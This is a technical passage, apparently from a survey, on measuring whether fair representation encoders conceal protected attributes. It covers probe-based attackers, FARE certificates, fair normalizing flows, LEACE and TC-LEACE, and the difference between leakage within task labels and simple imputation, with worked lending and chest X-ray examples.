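The first step isn't always true, though the second and third follow from it. A layer with a one-to-one activation may not be one-to-one itself, because its weight matrix can map different inputs to the same value before the activation is applied. Suppose X consists of sex and income, and a layer with weights 0 and 1 computes tanh(0 × sex + 1 × income). A man and a woman with the same income get the same Z. If income is unrelated to sex, Z contains no information about sex, even though tanh is one-to-one.

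The theorem holds if each weight matrix maps different inputs to different outputs, as an invertible square matrix does. A matrix that reduces the number of dimensions can't do this for all possible inputs, although the paper claims that different inputs stay different even then.

A weaker version is true for a finite dataset. For almost all weights, people with different X end up with different Z. Two different inputs x and x′ merge only if A(x − x′) = 0, which has probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs, so the probability that any pair merges is also zero. The same argument applies at each later layer.

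Training could still succeed, because it doesn't pick weights at random and could move them towards the exceptional values that merge people from different groups. When γ = 1, the loss includes no reward for predicting Y, so a deterministic encoder could minimise it by giving everyone the same Z.

A representation can give each person a distinct value without letting an attacker predict the protected attribute S for anyone new. Suppose every applicant in a dataset has a unique random ID number. Within the dataset, the ID determines ethnic group, because someone with a complete table of IDs and groups could look it up. The mutual information between ID and group, calculated from the dataset, is therefore as high as it can be, but the IDs are useless for predicting the group of an applicant who isn't in the table.

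For continuous data, reducing dimensions can remove information that would help predict the group of new people. Suppose X has two features that are independent and normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The groups are equal in size, and their means differ by 2 on the first feature only. The best classifier is right for 84 percent of people. If the encoder produces Z by projecting X onto a line at 60 degrees to the first feature's axis, the means are only 1 apart and the best accuracy falls to 69 percent. At 90 degrees it falls to 50 percent. Applying tanh afterwards doesn't change these accuracies. At all these angles, though, different people in a finite sample almost always get different values of Z.

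Cerrato and colleagues list several limits of their own theorem:

- ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't one-to-one. But if X can take only a finite number of values, I(Z; S) can take only a finite number too. It stays constant over ranges of weights and then jumps, so the usual training methods have no slope to follow.
- Computers store numbers with finite precision. In the common 32-bit format, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for both 17 and 20, so rounding merges inputs that would differ in exact arithmetic. Deliberately coarse rounding merges many more.
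- Noise can remove information, because the same Z may then come from different inputs.
- Information can be present without being easy to extract. If an encoder moves the groups closer together, a classifier may do worse even though the mutual information is unchanged.

A ReLU version of DebiasClassifier also failed to remove S consistently, and AutoML's scores changed little as γ increased. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU, so this failure must have another possible cause. The more likely explanation is that training left differences between the groups that the adversary missed and AutoML found. Noise and coarse rounding can erase small differences, which may be why the methods that use them did better.

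The theorem grew out of research on a different quantity, the information that a layer carries about the whole input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this quantity is vacuous in deterministic networks. Earlier researchers had estimated it by sorting each layer's outputs into bins, and concluded that networks lose information during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates measured how tightly the outputs clustered. Information about a protected attribute isn't vacuous in the same way, because for two groups it lies between 0 and 1 bit and an encoder can change it.

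Any noise or rounding used in the test must also be part of the system. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes networks that run with noisy activations from studies that add noise or binning only when measuring. If a tester rounds Z only for the probe, the test uses a different representation from the one the bank will receive.

### Noisy encoders and repeated copies

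When an encoder adds noise, a probe may fail to recover S from one copy of Z but succeed with many. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues tested this in *FairNVT* (2026) on an encoder for photographs of faces. The encoder uses a frozen image model to compute two embeddings: a task embedding, trained to predict an attribute such as smiling, and a sensitive embedding, trained to predict gender or age. It adds random noise to the sensitive embedding and joins the two into one longer vector, Z.

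Tang and colleagues trained attackers on Z and on its parts. The table shows balanced accuracy for two encoders, one meant to hide gender and the other age.

| What the attacker receives | Gender (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive embedding without noise | 99.0 | 80.1 |
| Sensitive embedding with noise | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Task embedding | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| Z, standard attacker | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Z, attacker with 3 hidden layers | 50.8 | 53.3 |
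| Z, attacker with 10 hidden layers | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| Z, averaging 5 noisy copies | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Z, averaging 50 noisy copies | 92.3 | 76.3 |

Tang and colleagues take the small effect of extra layers as a sign that gender and age are much harder to recover from Z. But Z contains the whole task embedding without noise. An attacker who discarded the other half of Z would score 68.6 percent for gender, so all three attackers on a single copy of Z scored at least 17 points below the best possible. They probably fitted the noise in the other half. A recipient could use the task embedding alone to produce a parity gap of at least 0.37 between men and women, whereas the standard attacker's score on Z implies a minimum of only 0.03.

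More layers don't guarantee a stronger attack. A ten-layer network can represent the rule "ignore the second half", but training may not find it.

Averaging copies works because independent noise partly cancels out. If the noise in one copy has variance σ², the noise in the average of k copies has variance σ²/k. With 50 copies, the standard deviation of the noise is about a seventh of the original.

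A simple model shows how quickly a small leak can grow. Suppose Z is one number, everyone in a group has the same value before noise, and the two groups' values differ by d standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the best balanced accuracy from k copies is

Φ(d√k / 2)

For d = 0.1, this is 52 percent with one copy, 64 percent with 50 and 94 percent with 1,000.

This matters for the noisy encoders that performed well in Cerrato and colleagues' experiment. A test with one copy per person supports a claim only about one copy. If the bank can request new encodings repeatedly, it can average them to reduce the noise. The credit bureau can prevent this by encoding each record once and returning the stored copy every time. But someone with several records or photographs may still have several copies with independent noise, so the tester should attack as many copies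 as a recipient could collect. If the recipient can run the encoder itself, it may also be able to read the embedding before the noise is added.

Rounding without noise doesn't have this weakness, because encoding the same record again gives the same Z.

### Choosing attackers and wording the result

No finite set of attackers can prove full concealment, but a tester can make it less likely that an easy attack has been missed. A reasonable procedure is:

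1. Decide what the strongest realistic attacker would have: how many sensitive labels, how many copies of each person's Z, and whether they could run the encoder.
2. Train several different kinds of model, including logistic regression, an ensemble of decision trees, nearest neighbours and MLPs of several sizes. If the encoder trained against an adversary, include a new network with the adversary's architecture.
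3. Rescale each number in Z to a standard deviation of 1 before training, so that very small differences are easier to learn. Attack any separate parts of Z as well as the whole.
4. Train the best attackers on a quarter, half and all of the available labels. If the validation score is still rising, an attacker with more labels would probably do better.
5. Keep adding larger models and new families until several additions in a row fail to raise the best validation score by more than a margin chosen in advance. Then test the best attacker once on new people.

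An attack on all of Z should do at least as well as an attack on any part of it. If it does worse, as with FairNVT, the attack on all of Z is too weak, and the tester should report the higher score.

A tester should report the attack as well as the score. For the first lender, the report might read: "We tried 12 kinds of attacker, each with 3,000 labelled applicants and one copy of Z per person. The one that did best on validation data had a balanced accuracy of 0.53 on 1,000 new applicants (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.56)." If someone later builds an attacker that scores 0.65, this statement will still be true, but a claim that the representation hides ethnic group would have been false from the start.

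## Guarantees that do not depend on the probe

Even if every classifier tested fails to recover the protected attribute from a representation Z, another may succeed. A tester can rule this out only with an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. If this distance is at most T, no classifier can predict group membership from Z with balanced accuracy above (1 + T)/2, and no classifier that bases its decisions on Z can have a parity gap above T.

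Finding the limit is the hard part. When Z is a list of decimal numbers, almost every person in a sample has a different Z. If we estimated the distance by counting how often each value occurs in each group, the groups would appear never to overlap, and the estimate would be 1 even if Z were pure noise.

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) call a usable limit on the parity gap a certificate. It must hold with a stated probability, given the data the encoding party has, for any distribution of people and any classifier a recipient trains. It must also be below 1 on real datasets, since no parity gap can exceed 1. They point out that many earlier papers proved a correct limit in terms of the best possible adversary, which nobody could compute, and then used a trained network in its place.

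### Counting people in cells

FARE makes counting possible by using an encoder with only a few possible outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their data. Everyone who reaches the same leaf, or cell, gets the same Z, so a recipient can't tell them apart. In one tree for US census data, a cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

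An ordinary decision tree chooses questions that separate people with different values of Y. FARE's tree chooses each question to minimise

(1 − γ) G_Y + γ (0.5 − G_S)

averaged over the resulting cells. G_Y is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in the cell with Y = 1, so it is zero when everyone in the cell has the same label. G_S is the same quantity for the protected groups. Its average is highest when every cell has the same mix of groups as the whole population, so a larger γ puts more weight on hiding S.

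Suppose a tree produces four cells, and two groups of equal size are spread across them like this:

| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.10. The best attacker guesses A in cell 1 and B in cells 3 and 4, and has a balanced accuracy of 0.55 whatever it guesses in cell 2. A bank that wanted the widest possible parity gap would approve only cell 1, and so approve 40 percent of A and 30 percent of B. A large neural network could do no better, because it would also receive only four different inputs.

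These calculations treat the shares as known, but the encoding party has to estimate them from a sample. FARE first writes the best balanced accuracy as

Σ_i P(cell i) × max{ P(A | cell i) / (2π_A), P(B | cell i) / (2π_B) }

and then allows for sampling error in each part:

1. It uses the training data to put a confidence interval around the overall group shares, π_A and π_B.
2. It uses held-out data to put an interval around the mix of groups in each cell.
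3. It averages the resulting upper limits over a further set of people, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average of bounded numbers is likely to be from the true average.

Jovanović and colleagues allow error probabilities of 0.5, 4 and 0.5 percent for the three steps, so the certificate holds with at least 95 percent confidence. Steps 2 and 3 need data from people who were not in the training data, because the tree's questions were chosen partly to make the groups look alike in that data.

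In the four-cell example, suppose each of the three datasets contains 10,000 people and matches the true shares exactly. The procedure then gives a certificate of about 0.19, although the true distance is 0.10. With 100,000 people in each dataset, the certificate is about 0.13. Some of the excess comes from cell 2, where the groups are equally common. A sample of 3,000 people can't rule out a mix of 52 to 48 there, so the procedure has to allow for one.

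More cells give recipients more detail about each person, but leave fewer people in each cell for estimating its mix. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under three settings:

| Setting | Maximum cells | Task accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fairness | 3 | 0.735 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Mostly fairness | 50 | 0.777 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
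| Balanced | 3 | 0.786 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 0.805 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Mostly accuracy | 3 | 0.786 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Mostly accuracy | 50 | 0.812 | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The FARE paper reports that its most accurate representations lose at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the original data, but these representations have loose certificates. In the table, tightening the certificate from 0.303 to 0.028 lowers accuracy by nearly eight points.

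FARE's certificate also held in a test on health-insurance data with age as the protected attribute. The certificate capped the parity gap at 0.391, and one classifier trained on FARE's output had a gap of 0.262. Another 24 classifiers of several kinds were then trained on the same output, half of them to predict age. Some had wider gaps than the first classifier, but none exceeded 0.391.

Accuracy can drop further if recipients use the cells for a new task. Jovanović and colleagues predicted five medical conditions from representations trained for a different purpose, keeping the measured parity gap below 0.20. FARE was more accurate than an earlier method, fair normalizing flows, on three conditions and over five points less accurate on the other two.

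### Invertible encoders

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) trains a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a neural network that can be run backwards and whose stretching of the data at any point is easy to calculate. The encoders keep all the detail in X, and the method calculates how common each value of Z is in each group.

Write f_s for the encoder of group s, and p_s for the density of inputs in that group, meaning how common different inputs are. The density of Z in the group is then

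log p(z | s) = log p_s(f_s⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂f_s⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The first term measures how common the input that maps to z is, and the second corrects for stretching. This calculation doesn't work for ordinary networks because they can send many inputs to the same z.

A tester who has both groups' densities can build the best possible attacker, which predicts the group with the higher density at z. The tester runs this attacker on a sample of people to estimate the total variation distance, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

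For categorical data, the encoder with the smallest distance needs no neural network. Suppose applicants of types A, B and C make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the majority, and 20, 50 and 30 percent of the minority. The encoder ranks the types by frequency within each group and gives types with the same rank the same code. The majority's A and the minority's B share code 1, the majority's B and the minority's C share code 2, and the majority's C and the minority's A share code 3. Each code is equally common in both groups, so the distance is zero.

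This can make Y harder to predict, because the most common type may usually repay in one group and usually default in the other. Balunović and colleagues therefore construct a second encoder that matches types only if they have the same predicted label. They choose between the two encoders at random, with a probability that sets the balance between accuracy and concealment.

On Adult, classifiers predicted income from the flows' representation with 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 85.9 to 86.1 percent for three adversarial methods. The calculated limit on any attacker's accuracy in predicting sex was 61.1 percent, which corresponds to a parity gap of at most 0.22. A trained attacker reached 59.6 percent. On two of the adversarial methods' representations, attackers from outside the family used in training reached about 85 percent. On the health-insurance data, the flows reduced a classifier's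 parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and its accuracy by 3.9 percent.

The 61.1 percent limit depends on the input densities, which nobody knows exactly. Balunović and colleagues estimate them with another model, so the limit applies to people drawn from that model's distribution. They prove that if each estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the true distance between the groups' representations exceeds the calculated distance by at most ε. If each estimate were off by up to 0.1, the limit on the parity gap would rise from 0.22 to 0.42, and the limit on an attacker's accuracy from 61 to 71 percent.

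"Fair Normalizing Flows" acknowledges that ε is often impossible to calculate in practice. It reports instead that attackers trained on real data had accuracy within the calculated limits. This is reassuring, but a weak attacker would stay within the limits even if they were wrong. Jovanović and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of fair normalizing flows, object that guaranteeing a density estimate requires restrictive assumptions about the data, such as how quickly the density can change. FARE does not need these assumptions.

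The flows can also encode a person only if that person's group is known, so a credit bureau could not use the method for applicants whose ethnic group it had not recorded. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, object that this requirement conflicts with privacy and that training one flow per group takes a lot of computation.

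### Choosing the limit in advance

With FARE, the encoding party learns what it can guarantee only after training the encoder. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, instead let the party choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. The algorithm trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the upper confidence limit on the gap is above ε, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

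The 2023 test bounds the parity gap using the inequality from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, which requires an upper limit on the mutual information between Z and S. A probe can't supply that limit, but a variational autoencoder can, because its training objective includes an upper limit on the information Z carries about a person's whole record. Z can't carry more information about S than about the whole record, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any trained adversary.

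The problem with this approach is that it makes predictions less accurate. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that guaranteeing a parity gap of at most 0.2 on Adult requires keeping the information below 0.0044 nats. The limit covers everything Z reveals about a person, so Z must carry less than a hundredth of the information in one coin flip. Correcting the inequality's loose factor of two would raise the limit only to about 0.018 nats. The encoder met the fairness target, but predictions of income were poor, and Luo and colleagues judged the approach impractical.

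Their new method, published in October 2025, uses an adversary instead. It trains a candidate encoder, then a separate network that predicts S from the finished representations. It runs this network on held-out people, computes a confidence interval for the parity gap in the network's predictions, and releases the encoder only if the interval's upper end is at most ε.

The guarantee therefore depends on the trained adversary. The proof assumes that the network is the best possible adversary, but Luo and colleagues say that they only approximate it. The confidence level covers the risk that the held-out sample is unrepresentative, but not the risk that a better adversary exists. If the network produces a gap of 0.03 and the best adversary could produce 0.20, testing on more held-out people only makes the tester more certain of the 0.03. The method is a probe with a confidence interval, so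 its result needs the same checks as any other probe's.

Those checks include the cut-off for predicting each group. On Adult, a network that predicts the more likely sex for each person might predict "man" for everyone and produce no parity gap, even if another rule could produce a gap of 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tested the 2025 method on three datasets, training it on 20 random samples for each target and allowing a 10 percent chance of failure. It kept the parity gap within the target in at least 90 percent of trials and returned an encoder in at least 90 percent of them. Some tests used classifiers trained to predict S, and most earlier methods often failed these tests. Because these classifiers were also trained networks, the results don't show that the targets hold for every possible attacker.

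They also report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the target gap. This is partly because the certificates cover every classifier, while the 2025 test measures the gap produced by one network.

Strict targets made it hard to obtain a useful encoder. On Adult, Luo and colleagues required a gap of at most 0.035 with 99 percent confidence, and varied a safety factor that makes training more cautious than the final test. With a factor of 1.5 or less, the algorithm never returned an encoder. With a factor of 1.75 or 2, it usually or always did, but the AUROC for the task was only 0.59. With a factor of 2.25 or more, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

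### Guarantees against linear predictors

A weaker guarantee covers only linear predictors but is much easier to obtain. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of S from Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy or squared error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that Z has this property exactly when every group has the same average Z.

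If the groups have the same average Z, no linear score a·Z + c can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant score. With such a loss, the average loss over a group's members is at least the loss at the group's average score. Groups with the same average Z also have the same average score, so predicting that score for everyone does at least as well. If the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to the best constant score lowers the cross-entropy.

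LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(Z) = Z − W⁺PW(Z − E[Z])

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes only one direction from an embedding that may have hundreds, and it needs no training. How much task accuracy falls depends on whether that direction also helps predict Y, as He and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

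The encoding party calculates the averages from a sample, so they may differ slightly among new people. He and colleagues point out that, on the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained logistic probe must give everyone the same score and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This result follows from the formula, so it is not evidence that Z hides S from anyone else.

Linear guardedness allows very large leaks. In the earlier example with equal numbers of men and women, every man was at Z = 0 and the women were split evenly between −1 and +1. Both groups average 0, so Z is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. Logistic regression does no better than chance, but a single threshold that labels everyone above 0.5 a woman correctly classifies all the men and half the women. A rule based on distance from 0 classifies everyone correctly.

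| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap if a bank approves everyone labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted logistic probe | 50% | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Distance from 0 | 100% | 1 |

The guarantee concerns convex losses. It does not cover applying a threshold to a linear score and counting wrong answers, because that count is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues also prove that linear guardedness gives every linear predictor statistical parity, but parity here means that the groups have the same average score. The share of each group above a threshold can still differ.

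Sinigaglia and colleagues build a similar guarantee into an encoder's training, with a penalty that pushes the groups' representations towards the same averages and variances. On Adult, classifiers using this encoder's output predicted income with 85.0 percent accuracy. Linear attackers predicted sex with 51.7 percent accuracy, but deep MLPs reached 57.5 percent. If the figures for sex are balanced accuracy, as the 50 percent chance level in the results suggests, a recipient could produce a parity gap of at least 0.15. Sinigaglia and colleagues' claim that their guarantee is substantially stronger than testing with trained adversaries holds for logistic classifiers, but the encoding party can't control which classifier recipients use.

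### People, attributes and recipients outside the guarantee

All these guarantees apply only to the population that the data came from and the attribute that the encoding party named. A certificate based on one country's applicants may not hold in another, and a certificate for ethnic group does not limit the gap between men and women. Separate certificates for ethnic group and sex place little limit on the gap between combinations of the two.

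Suppose an applicant pool contains equal numbers of majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women. An encoder sets Z = 1 for majority men and minority women, and Z = 0 for everyone else. Half of each ethnic group and half of each sex have Z = 1, so the distance is zero for both attributes. But a bank that approved only applicants with Z = 1 would refuse every minority man and every majority woman.

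The encoding party can prevent this by treating the four combinations as four groups. Jovanović and colleagues extend FARE to more than two groups by certifying every pair of groups and dividing the allowed error among the pairs. Four groups make six pairs, so each certificate needs a higher confidence level. Each is also estimated from fewer people, because the groups are smaller.

The guarantees also assume that recipients have one Z per person and nothing else. In the same example, neither Z nor sex alone reveals anything about ethnic group, but a bank that knows both can work out every applicant's ethnic group. With fair normalizing flows, a recipient who obtained the encoders and knew a person's group could recover that person's whole record. Having several records from one person can also weaken a guarantee. Suppose each person submits two applications whose cells are independent within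 each group. With the four-cell encoder, the distance between the groups' pairs of cells is then 0.14 instead of 0.10. It can be much larger if a person's two applications tend to fall in the same cell in one group but not in the other.

The encoding party often releases the task label Y with Z so that recipients can train their classifiers. He and colleagues therefore test attackers who know Y. Z may reveal nothing about S by itself but a great deal when combined with Y, as with sex in the example above.

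## When the protected attribute is correlated with the task

When the protected attribute S is associated with the task label Y, a probe can succeed for two reasons, and a single probe score mixes them. The representation Z may predict Y, which is itself a clue to S. Privacy researchers call this imputation. There may also be conditional leakage, meaning that Z gives information about S even among people who share the same task label.

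Suppose 90 percent of the first lender's majority applicants repay, but only 60 percent of its minority applicants.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 6,300 | 1,800 |
| Defaulted | 700 | 1,200 |

Any representation that predicts repayment perfectly must reveal at least Y, so the least revealing one is Z = Y, which is 1 for applicants who repay and 0 for those who default. The best probe predicts "minority" for defaulters and "majority" for everyone else. It is right for 7,500 applicants, or 75 percent, which is five percentage points above the majority-class baseline. Z still has no conditional leakage, because everyone with the same Y has the same Z.

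*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) tests attacks that use a trained model to infer an attribute missing from someone's record. On two datasets, imputation, which predicts the attribute from its correlations with the rest of the record without using the model, outperformed three existing attacks and roughly matched a fourth. The accuracy of those attacks was therefore poor evidence that the model had leaked anything.

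### The ceiling on what the task label reveals

He and colleagues measure imputation by using Y as a score for S and calculating its AUROC. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and draw one random person from each group. The person from group 1 ranks higher if they have Y = 1 and the other has Y = 0, and the two tie if their labels match. So

AUROC = r₁(1 − r₀) + ½[r₁r₀ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₀)] = ½ + (r₁ − r₀)/2

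If r₁ is smaller than r₀, the attacker reverses the score, so the most that Y alone can reveal is ½ + |r₁ − r₀|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. For the lender, it is ½ + 0.30/2 = 0.65.

The ceiling also limits attackers who use Z, as long as there is no conditional leakage. In that case, the distribution of an attacker's score depends only on Y. Let q be the probability that a random person with Y = 1 outscores a random person with Y = 0, counting ties as half. Two people with the same label are equally likely to outscore each other, so the attacker's AUROC is

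½ + (r₁ − r₀)(q − ½)

Since q lies between 0 and 1, this can't exceed the ceiling, so an AUROC above the ceiling is evidence of conditional leakage unless sampling error explains it. An AUROC below the ceiling is inconclusive, because the attacker may be making good use of conditional leakage but poor use of Y.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what Y reveals about S the fundamental leakage of the task, since anyone who receives a good prediction of Y also gets this information. They measure it as the logarithm of the ratio of the best accuracy in predicting S from Y to the majority-class baseline. This measure can be zero even when Y and S are associated, if the groups differ in size. For example, if 80 percent of the lender's minority repaid, the majority would outnumber the minority even among defaulters, by 700 to 600.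 The measure would then be zero, although the AUROC ceiling would be 0.55.

In a collection of face photographs, Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "attractive" and "male". Someone who knew only the "attractive" label could guess the "male" label slightly better than the baseline. People who share a photograph for one purpose might not expect that inference.

They also proved a limit on what any encoder can hide beyond this. If every label is possible for every input, as with subjective or noisy labels, a representation that improves predictions of Y must improve predictions of some other attribute by at least as much, even for an attacker who already knows Y. In their experiments, gradient reversal hid the attribute that had leaked most, but another attribute always leaked by more than the gain in predicting Y. Because the theorem guarantees only that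 some attribute will leak, it does not rule out hiding a particular one, such as ethnic group.

### Testing within each task label

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues give the attacker both Z and Y, then calculate AUROC only from pairs of people with the same Y. They average the results for the two labels, weighting each label by its number of pairs:

conditional AUROC = (n₁ × AUROC among Y = 1 + n₀ × AUROC among Y = 0) / (n₁ + n₀)

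Here n₁ and n₀ count the pairs that contain one person from each group. The lender has 6,300 × 1,800 = 11.34 million such pairs among people who repaid, but only 0.84 million among defaulters. Repayers therefore make up 93 percent of the weight in the average, so a severe leak among defaulters would barely change it. He and colleagues recommend also looking at each label's AUROC.

An attacker's scores can predict S within each label even when their overall AUROC looks harmless. About 58 percent of the lender's majority–minority pairs share a label. If the scores have an AUROC of 0.70 on those pairs and 0.50 on the rest, the overall AUROC is 0.62. That is below the ceiling of 0.65, so a comparison with the ceiling would miss the problem.

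Here too, how much an attacker can learn about S depends on what else the attacker knows. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips and Z is their exclusive-or, so Z is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. As in the earlier example with ethnic group and sex, an attacker who sees only Z learns nothing about S, but one who also sees Y can recover S exactly.

Logistic regression that receives Z and Y as two inputs still fails on this example because it gives Z the same weight for both labels. Z = 1 means S = 1 when Y = 0, but S = 0 when Y = 1. An MLP can learn this rule, and so can logistic regression if the tester trains a separate model for each label.

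The tester also needs to change the shuffled-label control by shuffling S only among people with the same Y. This preserves the association between S and Y but breaks any link between S and Z that Y doesn't explain.

### Why a useful representation can't pass both tests

In the exclusive-or example, Z by itself reveals nothing about Y either, so it would be no use to a lender. When Y has two values and the groups differ in how often Y = 1, any useful Z that fully conceals the protected attribute must have conditional leakage.

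To see why, suppose Z has neither kind of leak. Take any set A of representations, and let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 whose Z falls in A. Without conditional leakage, these shares are the same in both groups, so for group s

P(Z ∈ A | S = s) = a₀ + rₛ(a₁ − a₀)

The two groups' probabilities therefore differ by (r₁ − r₀)(a₁ − a₀). Full concealment requires this difference to be zero for every set A. If r₁ and r₀ differ, a₁ must equal a₀ for every A, which means Z carries no information about Y. So when Y is associated with S, any Z that is independent of S but informative about Y must reveal S among people with the same Y.

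Two encoders for the lender illustrate the choice. One sets Z = Y. The other sets Z = 1 for everyone who repays and for 900 of the 1,200 minority defaulters, so 90 percent of each group has Z = 1.

| | Z equals Y | Z = 1 for 90 percent of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC for S | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AUROC among people who repay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC among defaulters | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Demographic parity gap from approving Z = 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
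| Difference in approval rates among defaulters | 0 | 0.75 |

The second encoder conceals ethnic group completely from anyone who sees only Z. But anyone who also knows that a person with Z = 1 defaulted can be certain that the person belongs to the minority. The weighted conditional AUROC is only 0.526, because defaulters carry so little weight.

The proof depends on Y having two values. Suppose instead that Y has three. In the majority group, 50 percent pay on time, 30 percent pay late and 20 percent default. In the minority group, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. An encoder that reveals only whether someone pays late is useful, independent of S and free of conditional leakage.

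### Chest X-rays after erasure

He and colleagues tested how this conflict affects LEACE, which gives both groups the same average embedding. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Y is whether an image shows a collapsed lung, and S is whether it shows a chest tube. The two are strongly associated because doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. A collapsed lung appears in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so the ceiling is 0.886.

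The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. For each attack, they trained both a logistic regression and an MLP and used whichever did better on validation data.

Two common checks found no problem. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. The overall attacker, which received only the embedding, scored 0.804 on new patients. This was below the ceiling, so the check did not detect leakage beyond the diagnosis.

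But an attacker that was also given the diagnosis scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups, with a 95 percent interval of 0.744 to 0.797. When He and colleagues trained attackers on labels shuffled within diagnosis groups, the 97.5th percentile of the scores was 0.578. So the embeddings still contained information about which patients had chest tubes, even among patients with the same diagnosis.

The overall attack was also weaker than it could have been. An MLP trained to predict collapsed lungs from the same embeddings ranked images by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, without being trained on tube labels. It did this well probably in part because it had about four times as much training data as the attackers.

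The table gives AUROC for three versions of the embeddings. TC-LEACE is He and colleagues' alternative to LEACE.

| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis groups, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
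| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect. Suppose a collapsed lung raises the classifier's score by d on average, with or without a tube. Since collapsed lungs are 77 percentage points more common among images with tubes, those images would normally score 0.77d higher on average. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so an image with a tube must score 0.77d lower, on average, than one with the same diagnosis but no tube. An image of a collapsed lung treated with a tube then scores only 0.23d higher, on average, than an image with neither.

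The results fit this explanation. The linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.61 for distinguishing treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for untreated collapsed lungs.

He and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict how much accuracy linear classifiers will lose after LEACE. The prediction covers the part of the loss that comes from comparing images with and without tubes. The predicted loss was 0.146 and the actual loss was 0.128. They differ partly because LEACE equalises the averages only approximately for new patients.

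### Erasing within task labels

TC-LEACE equalises the groups' averages separately within each task label. It removes two directions instead of LEACE's one. The first is the difference in average embedding between images with and without tubes among patients with a collapsed lung, and the second is the same difference among patients without a collapsed lung. The hospital needs Y and S for each person to fit TC-LEACE, but can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing either.

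TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042, with almost the same leakage within diagnosis groups as LEACE. The overall attack was more successful after TC-LEACE than after LEACE because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association that the diagnosis implies. A tester who ran only the overall attack would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE revealed more beyond the diagnosis.

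Neither method stops MLPs from recovering the protected attribute, and TC-LEACE also has a weakness when groups are small. Only 170 images in the dataset show a tube but no collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions from about 100 training examples. Among patients without a collapsed lung, logistic regression scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE.

Another method, orthogonalisation, made the leak worse. It subtracts the overall average difference between images with and without tubes. Much of that difference comes from collapsed lungs, so the subtraction moves images with tubes away from other images with the same diagnosis. An MLP's AUROC within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944 after orthogonalisation.

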